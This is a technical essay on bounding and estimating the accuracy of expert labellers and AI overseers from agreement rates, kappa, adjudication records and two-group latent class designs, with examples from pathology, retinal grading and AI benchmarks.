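When two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 answers, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, an average of at least 10 each. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + A) ÷ 2, where A is the share of answers on which they agree, however their errors are related. This limit also holds when the experts differ in accuracy or there are more than two possible verdicts. It applies only to the average, so in this example one expert could be right every time and the other 80% of the time.

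Agreement between experts sets no comparable lower limit on their accuracy, because they could both be wrong whenever they agree. With 80% agreement, their average accuracy could in principle be as low as 10%. Nobody would believe that of qualified experts, but the agreement rate gives no reason to prefer an accuracy estimate of 85% to one of 70%.

Difficult items are one reason to expect shared mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the labeller, and temporary lapses, such as those from fatigue. Lapses mostly show up as disagreement. Difficulty affects everyone who labels the item, so it can lead two experts to the same wrong verdict.

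For example, suppose experts err on 2% of easy answers and 50% of hard ones, and a fifth of the answers are hard. Their accuracy is 88%, and they agree on 87% of answers if their errors are unrelated within each group. If the hard answers are instead misleading, so that experts err on 70% of them, accuracy falls to 84% but agreement rises to 88%. The formula for unrelated errors would then put the experts' accuracy at 94%, based on that 88% agreement.

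The ceiling is still useful. In the running example, the claim that the overseer reaches an accuracy of 0.85 holds for any expert accuracy up to 0.90, if the overseer and the expert err independently. If a second, equally accurate expert labelled the same answers and agreed with the first on 80% of them, their accuracy could not exceed 0.90, so the claim would hold whatever mistakes the two experts shared. The analyst would have to allow for sampling error. With 200 double-labelled answers, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points for an agreement rate of 80% and about 2.8 points for the ceiling.

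### Why kappa is not accuracy

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each gave their usual mix of verdicts at random. If C is that chance agreement,

kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

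Kappa falls when one kind of item is rare, even if the experts' accuracy stays the same. Two experts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and independent errors agree on 82% of answers at any prevalence. If half the answers are flawed, each expert flags half of them, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. If 5% are flawed, each expert flags 14%, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25. On a commonly used scale, 0.64 counts as "substantial" agreement and 0.25 as "fair".

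*Towards a New Standard*, a study of microscopy in breast surgery, gives an example with 146 pairs of readings by two pathologists. They agreed on whether a tumour was present in 97.3% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.942. They agreed more often, in 98.6%, on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, but kappa was only 0.651. Chance agreement on suitability works out to about 96%, presumably because nearly every specimen was suitable, and at that level two disagreements are enough to lower kappa this much.

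The same thing can happen with AI benchmarks. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated how relevant engineering documents were to a query. One pair agreed on 76.7% of items and another on 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36.

Kappa is also limited as a guide to accuracy because it corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes, so two experts who make exactly the same errors have a kappa of 1. An analyst who knows how often each expert gives each verdict can calculate C, the agreement expected by chance. The raw agreement is then kappa × (1 − C) + C, which the analyst can use in the formula with a stated value of p.

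Agreement between experts can be converted to an accuracy only if "agreement" means giving the same verdict. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) had clinical experts rank AI answers and counted two ranks as agreeing if they were no more than one place apart. The resulting kappas, from 0.645 to 0.808 across all tasks, therefore can't be converted.

### Three or more labellers

With three or more labellers, the pattern of agreement between them can show which are more accurate. The best-known method is the latent class model for human labels that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It gives each labeller a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each verdict for each true state. When each answer is either flawed or sound, the matrix reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity.

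The algorithm can start from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeller's error rates from that guess, then revises the guess by using those rates to weight the verdicts. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

A simple case shows where the information comes from. If labellers err independently, and equally often on flawed and sound answers, then for any two of them

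2A₁₂ − 1 = (2e₁ − 1)(2e₂ − 1).

Three experts give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose the first and second agree on 86% of answers, the first and third on 80%, and the second and third on 74%. Their accuracies are then 0.97, 0.88 and 0.82 respectively. Because each equation uses only one pair of experts, an evaluation could estimate the agreement rates from two labels per item by rotating the three experts.

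The model assumes that every item has one true label, that labellers err independently given that label, and that a labeller's error rates are the same for easy and hard items. It must also assume that labellers are usually right, since swapping "flawed" and "sound" throughout would fit the data equally well. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a recent model of the same family, builds this last assumption into the prior, on the grounds that people who have passed training or screening are generally correct.

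Shared mistakes can make the model's accuracy estimates badly wrong. Suppose two experts trained together, each has an accuracy of 0.80, and each repeats 85% of the other's errors, so they agree on 94% of answers. A third expert has an accuracy of 0.90 and errs independently, and so agrees with each of the others on only 74%. The equations give the first two an accuracy of 0.97 and the third 0.76. They therefore rank the most accurate expert last, and more items would only make the analyst more confident in that ranking.

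### Agreement and accuracy on the same verdicts

To find p, researchers need the experts' verdicts on a set of items and correct answers for the same items that don't depend on those experts. Such answers are hard to get in pathology, where the reference diagnosis normally comes from other pathologists.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched a reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. The three specialists who set the reference had independently given the same diagnosis for 75% of the slides, so pairs of them agreed on at most 83% of slides on average, and their average accuracy could be at most 92%. Their first diagnoses matched the final reference 90% of the time.

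That figure is so close to the maximum because the specialists were scored against their own consensus, so a mistake they all made would count as correct. The 75.3% for the other pathologists doesn't have this problem, but a correct diagnosis would still count as wrong if the panel had made a mistake.

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to sort 792 suspicious skin lesions into four categories. All eight agreed on 53.5% of lesions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.701, which corresponds to about 80% agreement between any two experts. At most one of two experts who disagree can be right, so the experts' average accuracy was at most about 90%. The study treated the majority diagnosis as correct, and the most experienced panel member decided cases without a majority. The vote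 counts imply that an expert's diagnosis matched the panel's label at most 87% of the time. Pathologists at the local hospitals, who had no vote, matched it in 85.1% of cases. In both figures, a diagnosis counts as correct if it matches the panel's label, even when most of the panel was wrong.

Agreement was much lower for non-invasive melanomas. All eight experts agreed on only 10 of the 73 lesions that the panel put in this category, and kappa was 0.428. Individual experts called between 4.7% and 18.6% of all lesions non-invasive melanoma, so they evidently used different thresholds for the diagnosis.

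This also affects studies that treat the pathology report as the truth. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from magnified images whether each of 184 melanomas was invasive, and their judgments matched the pathology report 67.4 to 76.1% of the time. The report comes from outside the group of observers, as an estimate of p requires. But it depends on the same distinction between in situ and invasive melanoma that Haggenmüller's experts found hard, so some of the observers' apparent errors may be errors in the report.

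Recchia and colleagues gave clinicians medical exam questions, and the results provide a rough value of p for experts judging AI answers. The second clinician missed the keyed answer on 97 of the roughly 153 questions that the first clinician missed, so p was about 0.63. If their errors had been unrelated, p would have been below one half, because each clinician missed the keyed answer on fewer than half of the questions overall. Errors in the key may have inflated p, but much of the overlap may well be real, because both clinicians had read the same GPT-4 answer, which could have misled them both.

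### Agreement in recent AI evaluations

HealthBench is a test in which physicians judge whether an AI's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians, on 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, and pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Because 77% of the verdicts were passes, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.38.

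Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55 to 75% for physician agreement, taken from the original HealthBench paper. This range may be lower because that paper used F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error. The version it used also gives passes and failures equal weight. An analyst should check what a published figure measures before using it in the formula.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by human experts, without telling them which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations, and a comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between graders was 70.8%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who chose at random between a win, a tie and a loss would score 56%.

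The formula isn't exact for such a measure, but the upper limit on accuracy still holds if accuracy is scored with the same half credit. The distance between two graders' verdicts can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth, so their average loss is at least half of 29.2%, or 14.6%.

*MKA* (2026) reports far higher agreement on professional tasks. Its human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict on 99.8% of comparisons, and all three raters agreed on 99.7% of the criteria.

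The table gives the average accuracy that each agreement rate permits. The last column uses the value of p from the clinicians above.

| Evaluation | Agreement | Ceiling | Unrelated errors | p = 0.5 | p = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 78% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| *GDPval* (approximate, because of ties) | 70.8% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

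For HealthBench and *GDPval*, the choice of p moves the estimate by 17 to 21 points, which is wider than many of the expert panels' ranges. For *MKA*, the choice hardly changes the estimate unless p is extremely high. One likely reason is that a narrow pass/fail criterion leaves less to judgment than a comparison of two whole reports. Raters may judge very accurately whether the work meets the criteria, but that isn't evidence that the criteria capture everything that makes the work good.

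Agreement also depends on which AI systems produced the answers. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's. An agreement rate measured on an older model's work may therefore overstate how much graders would agree about a newer model's work.

An overseer can agree with an expert more often than another expert does, although *MKA* calls agreement between humans a ceiling for its automated rater. If two experts with unrelated errors agree on 80% of answers, each is 89% accurate, so a perfect overseer would match either of them 89% of the time.

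Two people who agree with an expert equally often can differ in accuracy. Suppose two experts each have an accuracy of 0.80 and repeat half of each other's mistakes, so they agree on 80% of answers. An overseer who also agrees with the first expert on 80% of answers, but repeats only a fifth of that expert's mistakes, has an accuracy of 0.92.

### When neither expert is wrong

The formula assumes that every item has a right answer, but some items don't. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one shared truth from tasks where the true label can differ between people, as it may for hate speech or sentiment. On the second kind, two experts can disagree without either making a mistake. *GDPval* mixes the two kinds, because its graders considered style and format as well as correctness.

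Treating disagreements over arguable answers as errors makes the experts look less accurate than they are. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of answers, but a tenth of the answers are arguable and the experts disagree on half of those. The arguable answers then account for 5 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement. On the remaining answers, the experts disagree 16.7% of the time. Excluding the arguable answers therefore raises the ceiling on the experts' average accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92, and the estimate that assumes unrelated errors from 0.89 to 0.91.

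It is hard to identify the arguable items by looking for splits between experts. In HealthBench, separate groups of physicians had marked which questions involved uncertainty. Graders split about as often on cases with no uncertainty (13.2%) as on cases with genuine medical ambiguity (13.4%), but they split on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked information. Physicians who fill a gap with different assumptions could both be right, and an evaluator could prevent many of those splits by supplying the missing details. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how many of the splits were lapses.

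Zhang and colleagues prove that if raters comparing two responses aren't allowed to declare a tie, the number of ties can't be inferred from their choices. A 60 to 40 split could mean that there are no ties, or that half of the true verdicts are ties and the other half divide 30 to 20. Similarly, if experts must answer "flawed" or "sound", their answers don't show how often they would have chosen neither.

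An evaluator can let experts mark an answer as arguable, as Guo's volunteer could mark an image as unclear, and report those answers separately. The prior on expert accuracy then applies only to answers that have a correct verdict, and the evaluator should calculate the agreement rate behind it from those answers alone. But experts may also use the label to avoid judging hard answers that do have a correct verdict. Dropping those answers would raise agreement and make the experts look more accurate than they are on the full set.

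## Priors from past adjudication records

Organisations that collect expert labels often have two experts label each item. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides the final label, a step known as adjudication. If the organisation kept its records, an analyst can calculate the share of original labels that matched the final labels and base a prior for expert accuracy on it.

Past adjudication records come from the same experts, labelling the same kind of item under their usual instructions and time pressure. Unlike an agreement rate alone, they also show which expert the third reviewer overruled. Their main fault is that they usually omit every mistake the experts agreed on.

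### Mistakes that never reach the third reviewer

Suppose two experts label the same 1,000 AI answers as flawed or sound and disagree on 160 of them. A third reviewer settles those 160, and the labels on the other 840 become final without review. Each dispute ends with one label overturned and one upheld, so 160 of the 2,000 original labels are overturned and 92% survive. This doesn't establish that the experts are right 92% of the time, because they may both be wrong on some of the 840 answers that no one reviewed.

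However, an expert's mistake comes to light only if the other expert didn't make it too. In the earlier notation, with p as the shared-error rate between the two experts,

error rate found = (1 − e)(1 − p),

and the correction is

e = 1 − (share of labels overturned) ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of errors the other expert repeats (p) | Apparent accuracy of an expert who is right 85% of the time | True accuracy if 92% of labels survive |
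|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 87% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 0.84 |
| 0.63 | 94% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 0.60 |

The correction can reverse the result of an evaluation. In the running example, the overseer agrees with the expert on 78% of answers. If the overseer and the expert err independently, an expert accuracy of 0.92 implies an overseer accuracy of 0.83. But if the experts repeat half of each other's mistakes, the same records imply an expert accuracy of 0.84, which raises the implied overseer accuracy to 0.91.

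With only two possible verdicts, the average share of labels overturned is always half the disagreement rate, even if the third reviewer decides by coin toss. The 92% is therefore just the highest average accuracy possible given the experts' 84% agreement.

Adjudication adds information about how the two experts differ in accuracy. If the third reviewer is always right and, across 1,000 items, overturns 40 of the first expert's labels and 120 of the second's, the first expert is 8 percentage points more accurate. Shared mistakes don't affect this gap, because they lower both experts' accuracy equally.

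### When the third reviewer is wrong

Disputed items tend to be hard, so the third reviewer is probably less accurate on them than on ordinary items. If the third reviewer is right in a share t of disputes, regardless of which expert is wrong, the recorded gap in accuracy between the two experts is 2t − 1 times the true gap. At t = 0.8, a true gap of 8 points is recorded as 4.8 points.

A third reviewer who sees the first two labels may also be swayed by them, or by knowing who gave them. Suppose the third reviewer overturns 56 of a senior expert's labels and 104 of a junior's. The values in any row of the table below would produce that record.

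| How the third reviewer decides | Senior's unshared errors | Junior's unshared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 56 | 104 |
| Correctly in 80% of disputes | 40 | 120 |
| Sides with the senior in 30% of disputes, and decides 90% of the rest correctly | 80 | 80 |

In the last row the two experts are equally accurate, and the whole difference between them comes from deference.

Some adjudication procedures leave a lot of room for one expert to give way to another without being persuaded. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes how pairs of specialists settled the grades of retinal photographs. They first graded each image independently, then took turns revising their grades, each time seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three gradings each, a separate senior specialist decided. The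 final grade would be the same whether one specialist persuaded the other with a good argument or the other simply gave way. The study doesn't measure how often either happened, so an analyst who uses records like these should allow for both.

In some organisations, a label gets a second look only when someone contests it, and people mostly contest labels that hurt them and that they expect to overturn. Suppose people appeal 50 of 1,000 labels and 40 of the appeals succeed. We can infer almost nothing about the other 950 labels from the 80% success rate, but the 4% of labels overturned is close to a minimum for the error rate. If people appealed only a quarter of the wrong labels, the true error rate would be 16%. An AI developer would also be much more likely to contest a "flawed" verdict on its model's answer than a "sound" one, so its appeals could reveal something about the experts' specificity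 but very little about their sensitivity.

### Evidence from retinal photographs

Specialists grade diabetic damage to the retina from photographs, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority votes with adjudicated grades on 1,813 photographs. Three retina specialists graded every photograph independently, then together reviewed the ones they had disagreed on.

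The review changed 113 of the majority grades (6%), raising 97 and lowering 16. Measured against the final grades, the individual specialists had detected 74 to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of about 99%. As a majority, they had detected 88% and missed 25 of 210 cases. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy.

A single accuracy figure would hide this pattern. Each specialist's original verdict on whether disease was at least moderate matched the final verdict for 96 to 97% of photographs, because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes. An analyst with similar records should build separate priors for sensitivity and specificity.

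The specialists' mistakes look unrelated in these data. If their errors were independent, the majority vote should have missed about 13% of cases, given their individual sensitivities, and it missed 12%. But this is weak evidence of independence, because nobody reviewed the photographs that all three had graded the same. If 50 of the 1,478 photographs recorded as free of retinopathy actually showed moderate disease that all three specialists had missed, the best specialist's sensitivity would fall from 82% to 66%. When flaws are rare, the estimate of sensitivity can change a great deal if even a small share of the agreed items contain missed flaws.

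The specialists also helped set the standard by which Krause and colleagues scored them. During the review, they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. They later said they had graded more precisely than is typical in everyday practice. Some of the overturned grades may therefore have been reasonable under the looser definitions they started with. For macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had used a different definition, and Krause and colleagues excluded their independent grades from the later analyses. An analyst should not count a label as an expert error if the reviewers overturned it only because the grading definitions had changed.

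Discussion also can't supply information that the photograph lacks. Krause and colleagues note that properly diagnosing macular edema generally requires stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. They suggest using such scans in future studies, but they had none to compare with their adjudicated grades. For an AI-written program, the equivalent would be to run it instead of asking a third person to read it.

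### Discrepant analysis

In some evaluations, a disagreement between the expert and the overseer triggers a review. Microbiologists call this design discrepant analysis and have argued about it since the 1990s. New tests that amplify DNA seemed to detect infections, such as chlamydia, that the standard culture test missed. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, describe how laboratories usually handled this. When the new test was positive and the reference test negative, laboratories ran one or more further tests and reclassified the person as infected if these were positive.

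Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis overestimates sensitivity and specificity, even if a perfect test resolves the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually favours the test under evaluation. Its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and matters most for sensitivity when few specimens are abnormal.

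Green and colleagues defended the method, arguing that its estimates of specificity are typically less biased than those from a direct comparison with culture. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, replied that the overestimates can be clinically important. He also objected in principle that a new test should never help determine who has the disease. McAdam (2001), in a reply to a letter in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology*, expressed surprise and disappointment at how often researchers still used the method.

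In the running example, the expert and the overseer disagree on 88 of the 400 answers. Suppose a perfect third reviewer resolves those 88, and the analyst treats the revised labels as the truth. The analyst then counts every mistake that both judges made as correct for both. This raises the overseer's estimated accuracy by (1 − e)p, where p is now the share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats. The results below assume an expert accuracy e of 0.85.

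| | Overseer repeats 10% of the expert's errors | Overseer repeats 70% |
|---|---|---|
| True overseer accuracy | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Agreement with the original expert labels | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with the revised labels | 0.915 | 0.825 |

Resolving the disagreements brings the estimate much closer to the truth when the overseer and the expert share few mistakes, as the method's defenders would expect, but makes it worse than the raw agreement rate when they share many. The two methods are equally far off when the overseer repeats exactly a third of the expert's errors. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often the overseer and the expert make the same mistakes, which discrepant analysis can't measure.

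The problem is worse when flaws are rare. If the two judges err independently, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the first column, the overseer's true sensitivity is 0.90. Discrepant analysis estimates it at 0.92 when 25% of answers are flawed and at 0.95 when 2% are. The estimate is higher at 2% because sound answers that both judges wrongly flagged make up over 40% of the answers counted as flawed.

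The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, eventually adopted this criticism as official advice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells companies not to calculate sensitivity or specificity from results revised in this way. The agency says it knows of no valid way to estimate either from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect resolver. A later systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that the method is typically not recommended.

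Resolving the disagreements can still show which judge is better. According to the FDA, a perfect resolver reveals which of two tests is right more often but not by how much. That limit applies to sensitivity and specificity. The gap in overall accuracy can be calculated from the disagreements alone, because shared mistakes cancel out. In the first column of the table, the third reviewer would side with the overseer in 54 disputes and with the expert in 34, so the overseer is right on 20 more answers out of 400, a lead of 5 percentage points. *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* (Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues, 2001) makes the related point that when researchers have confirmed only some of the results, relative measures of accuracy are less prone to bias than absolute ones. An evaluator who only wants to know whether overseers outperform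 experts may therefore not need a prior on expert accuracy if a very reliable third reviewer is available.

### Verification bias

Discrepant analysis is a form of verification bias, which arises when researchers check the truth for only some items and the choice depends on the results of the tests they are studying. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this feature, since a model's failures determined which tasks the engineers reviewed.

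Shared mistakes also affect the size of the bias in some cancer screening trials. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examined trials in which participants have two tests in series and many never learn for certain whether they had the disease. The bias depended on how common the disease is, how many participants undergo an elective procedure, and how likely the two tests are to miss the same case.

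A common correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that unchecked patients with a given test result have the disease as often as checked patients with the same result. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* used it to fill in the missing diagnoses of patients whose breast samples nobody had verified by histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. The same approach would work for adjudicated labels, but only if someone has checked some of the items on which the experts agreed, because the analyst needs those checks to fill in the rest.

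### AI benchmarks with partial double review

Builders of AI benchmarks often double-review only part of their data because expert time is expensive. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a test of over 8,000 multiple-choice questions from UK public health guidance. Staff reviewed a random sample of 800. Pairs of reviewers first checked 150 of these, and the whole group settled any discrepancies. Reviewers from that round then checked the other 650 alone.

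They estimated that 5.5% of the questions in the benchmark were invalid or ambiguous, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 7.3%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and reviewer errors could easily put the true rate outside it. The true rate would be 7.6% if reviewers missed 40% of the invalid questions and wrongly rejected 1% of the valid ones, or 2.9% if they missed 10% and wrongly rejected 3%.

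Harris and colleagues also report a separate exercise on 150 questions from an early version of the project. Two experts agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.39, and then settled their disagreements on a panel with a third person. The two experts' average accuracy was at most about 90%, and it was about 81% if each repeated half of the other's mistakes. The panel probably provided little independent check, since two of its three members had already taken opposing positions.

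Neither figure should be used directly in a prior for the reviewers who worked alone. The early questions contained many more faults than the final ones. The first round of the later review was also meant to find and correct inconsistencies in how people applied the protocol, so the reviewers were probably more accurate in the second round. An evaluator who uses records from a training or trial phase may underestimate the same experts' accuracy later.

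### What a usable record contains

The most important addition is a random sample of the items on which the experts agreed. The FDA describes a suitable design, in which researchers check such a sample along with every disagreement.

Suppose the organisation with 1,000 double-labelled answers also sends 100 of the 840 agreed ones to the third reviewer, who finds that 8 have the wrong label. This suggests that about 67 of the 840 are wrong. Each expert has then made about 147 mistakes on average, 80 that the other didn't make and 67 that both made, for an accuracy of about 0.85. The shared-error rate is 67 ÷ 147, or 0.46. The analyst must scale up the sample of agreed answers before combining it with the disputed ones, because the 260 reviewed answers include all of the disputes but few of the agreements. Among those 260 answers alone, 34% of the original labels were wrong.

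The sample of 100 agreed answers puts expert accuracy between about 0.79 and 0.89. A beta prior with this range has about the same weight as 230 items of known status, although the record covers 1,000. Checking 400 agreed answers would narrow the range to about 0.83 to 0.88 if the error rate stayed the same. An organisation that has kept its agreed items could draw such a sample years later, although older records may need to be discounted further.

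The third reviewer should not see the earlier labels or know whether the experts disagreed. Mixing the agreed items in with the disputed ones hides which are which. A reviewer who knows that two experts gave the same verdict will probably hesitate to overturn it, and the sample will then miss some of the shared mistakes it was meant to find. Ideally, the reviewer should also come from outside the original group or have access to a stronger test, because someone with the same training may repeat the same mistakes even when working blind.

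Finally, the organisation has to keep the original labels, along with who gave them and which version of the instructions applied. Many datasets store only the final verdict, so nobody can work out how often the experts disagreed or who was overruled. Recent test evaluations in microbiology are a good model. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, ran additional tests on discordant results where enough of the specimen remained. It reported what those tests found but calculated the panel's performance from the original, unresolved results.

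## The case for avoiding informative priors

The evaluation's own data can hardly correct the priors described so far. A critic can fairly say that such a prior is an assumption, and that a 95% interval built on it looks more like a measurement than it is. An evaluator could also abuse the choice of prior, making overseers look good simply by assuming that experts are less accurate.

Someone who avoids informative priors has two honest options. They can report the whole range of answers that the data allow, or they can change the model or the study until the data can determine a single answer. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, describes the second option as the conventional wisdom about nonidentifiable models.

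### A bound that needs only a floor

The earlier formula for overseer accuracy was A + (1 − e)(1 − 2p), where A is the agreement rate, e is the expert's accuracy and p is the share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the term 1 − 2p lies between −1 and 1. So

A − (1 − e) ≤ overseer accuracy ≤ A + (1 − e).

Correcting a wrong expert label changes the overseer's score only on that item, so correcting every wrong label can't change the total score by more than the share of labels that are wrong. This holds however the expert's and the overseer's errors are related. An analyst who will assume only a minimum expert accuracy can still bound the change at one minus that minimum.

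The table applies this to the 400 answers in the running example, where agreement was 0.78. The last column gives the limits for sensitivity, calculated by assuming the wrong labels fall where they help or hurt the overseer most.

| Expert accuracy is at least | Overseer accuracy | Overseer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58–0.98 | 0.02–1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.68–0.88 | 0.46–0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.54–0.74 |
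| 0.99 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.64 |

Sampling error also widens the accuracy ranges by about 0.04 at each end. An accuracy floor of 0.80 barely constrains sensitivity, because 80 wrong labels could fall on all but one of the 81 answers that both judges flagged.

The bound still implies that the overseer is less accurate than the expert if expert accuracy is above 0.89, whatever mistakes they share. The threshold was 0.874 with independent errors, so dropping that assumption raises it only slightly. The claim that the overseer reaches 0.85 accuracy is false if expert accuracy is above 0.93, but no floor can confirm it, since even perfect experts would imply an overseer accuracy of only 0.78.

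A similar bound applies to comparisons between two methods of oversight. If both are scored against the same labels, the true gap between them lies within 2(1 − e) of the gap in agreement, where e is the accuracy of the labels. Jain's group found that combining people and AI scored 3.6 points higher than AI alone. Some pattern of label errors could account for that whole lead unless the golden labels were more than 98.2% accurate.

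The floor also needs a source. Suppose someone checks 100 of the 400 expert labels and finds 95 of them right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for partly checked data of this kind, which allow every unchecked item to be right or every one to be wrong. Here the bounds are 0.24 and 0.99. If the 100 labels were a random sample, sampling theory narrows the range to roughly 0.89 to 0.98. Critics of priors want this kind of justification, which rests on how the evaluator chose the labels.

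### Two groups with different shares of flaws

The best-known change to the study design comes from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), which applies two imperfect tests to two groups with different disease prevalence. The results give three free numbers per group, six in all. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and a prevalence for each group. If the tests' errors are also independent, the data can determine all six.

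The 400 answers in the running example could have come from two groups of 200:

| | Both flag | Only the expert flags | Only the overseer flags | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 63 | 23 | 21 | 93 |
| Group 2 | 18 | 26 | 18 | 138 |
| Total | 81 | 49 | 39 | 231 |

The totals alone are consistent with perfect experts, but the separate groups are not if error rates must be the same in both. With perfect experts, the overseer would have caught 63 of 86 flaws in group 1 (73%) but only 18 of 44 in group 2 (41%). The explanation that fits both groups is that experts have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the overseer has 0.90 for both, and 40% of the answers in group 1 are flawed, compared with 10% in group 2. False alarms make up a larger share of the experts' flags where flaws are rare, so the overseer seems to miss more flaws in group 2.

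As with the Dawid and Skene model, a mirror-image solution fits the data equally well. In that solution, 60% of the answers in one set and 90% in the other are flawed, and both judges are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter therefore still need prior knowledge that the standard test does better than chance.

Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% in the school group and 71.7% in the sanatorium group, and the Mantoux and Tine tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check isn't fully independent. With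 prevalences this far apart, a cruder method gave almost the same error rates for the Tine test. It treated the Mantoux test as perfect and used the school group to estimate false positives and the sanatorium group to estimate misses.

Hui and Walter suggest that it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own two tests hardly seem unrelated, since both are skin tests.

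### How the design could fail for AI answers

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists two assumptions of this approach, among others: sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, and the tests are conditionally independent. Equal error rates are hard to believe for AI answers. The obvious way to get groups with different shares of flaws is to take answers from a weaker and a stronger model, but the stronger model's flaws will probably be subtler. The counts in the table would be the same if the experts were perfect and the overseer caught 73% of the weaker model's flaws and 41% of the stronger model's. An evaluator who ran the two-group analysis on such data would report that experts are right 85% of the time, even though they had made no mistakes.

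Something like this may have happened with a COVID-19 test. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* (Hartnack, Nilius and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed results from 1,462 people in Switzerland who had both a rapid antigen test and a PCR test. It split the sample into people with symptoms, people exposed to a case, and people tested for other reasons. The original study scored the antigen test against PCR and estimated its sensitivity at 65.3%. The three-group model gave an estimate of 82.7%, with an interval from 66.8 to 100%.

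The antigen test detected 81 of 116 PCR-positive people with symptoms (70%) but only 11 of 25 without (44%). Under a model that assumes constant sensitivity, much of that difference has to come from false positives on the PCR test, and PCR's estimated specificity was 97.7%. But people without symptoms may carry less virus, which would make the antigen test more likely to miss them. Hartnack and colleagues themselves call constant sensitivity questionable, mention virus levels as a possible reason, and warn that the prevalences differed by less than 10 percentage points.

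Experts may also judge differently when they know which group an answer came from, as one of Recchia's clinicians seemed to after learning that the AI was usually wrong. An evaluator can reduce this problem by mixing the answers and hiding which group each came from. This does not prevent shared mistakes, though. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can mislead both the expert and the overseer, and the standard two-group model has no term for that.

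The data would not reveal the fault either. With two judges and two groups, the data have six degrees of freedom and the model has six unknowns, so no degrees of freedom are left to test the model's assumptions. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) treats this as a separate danger of expanding Bayesian models. An expanded model may estimate parameters badly, and it may also become hard to tell when the model is wrong.

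### When adding or removing an assumption helps

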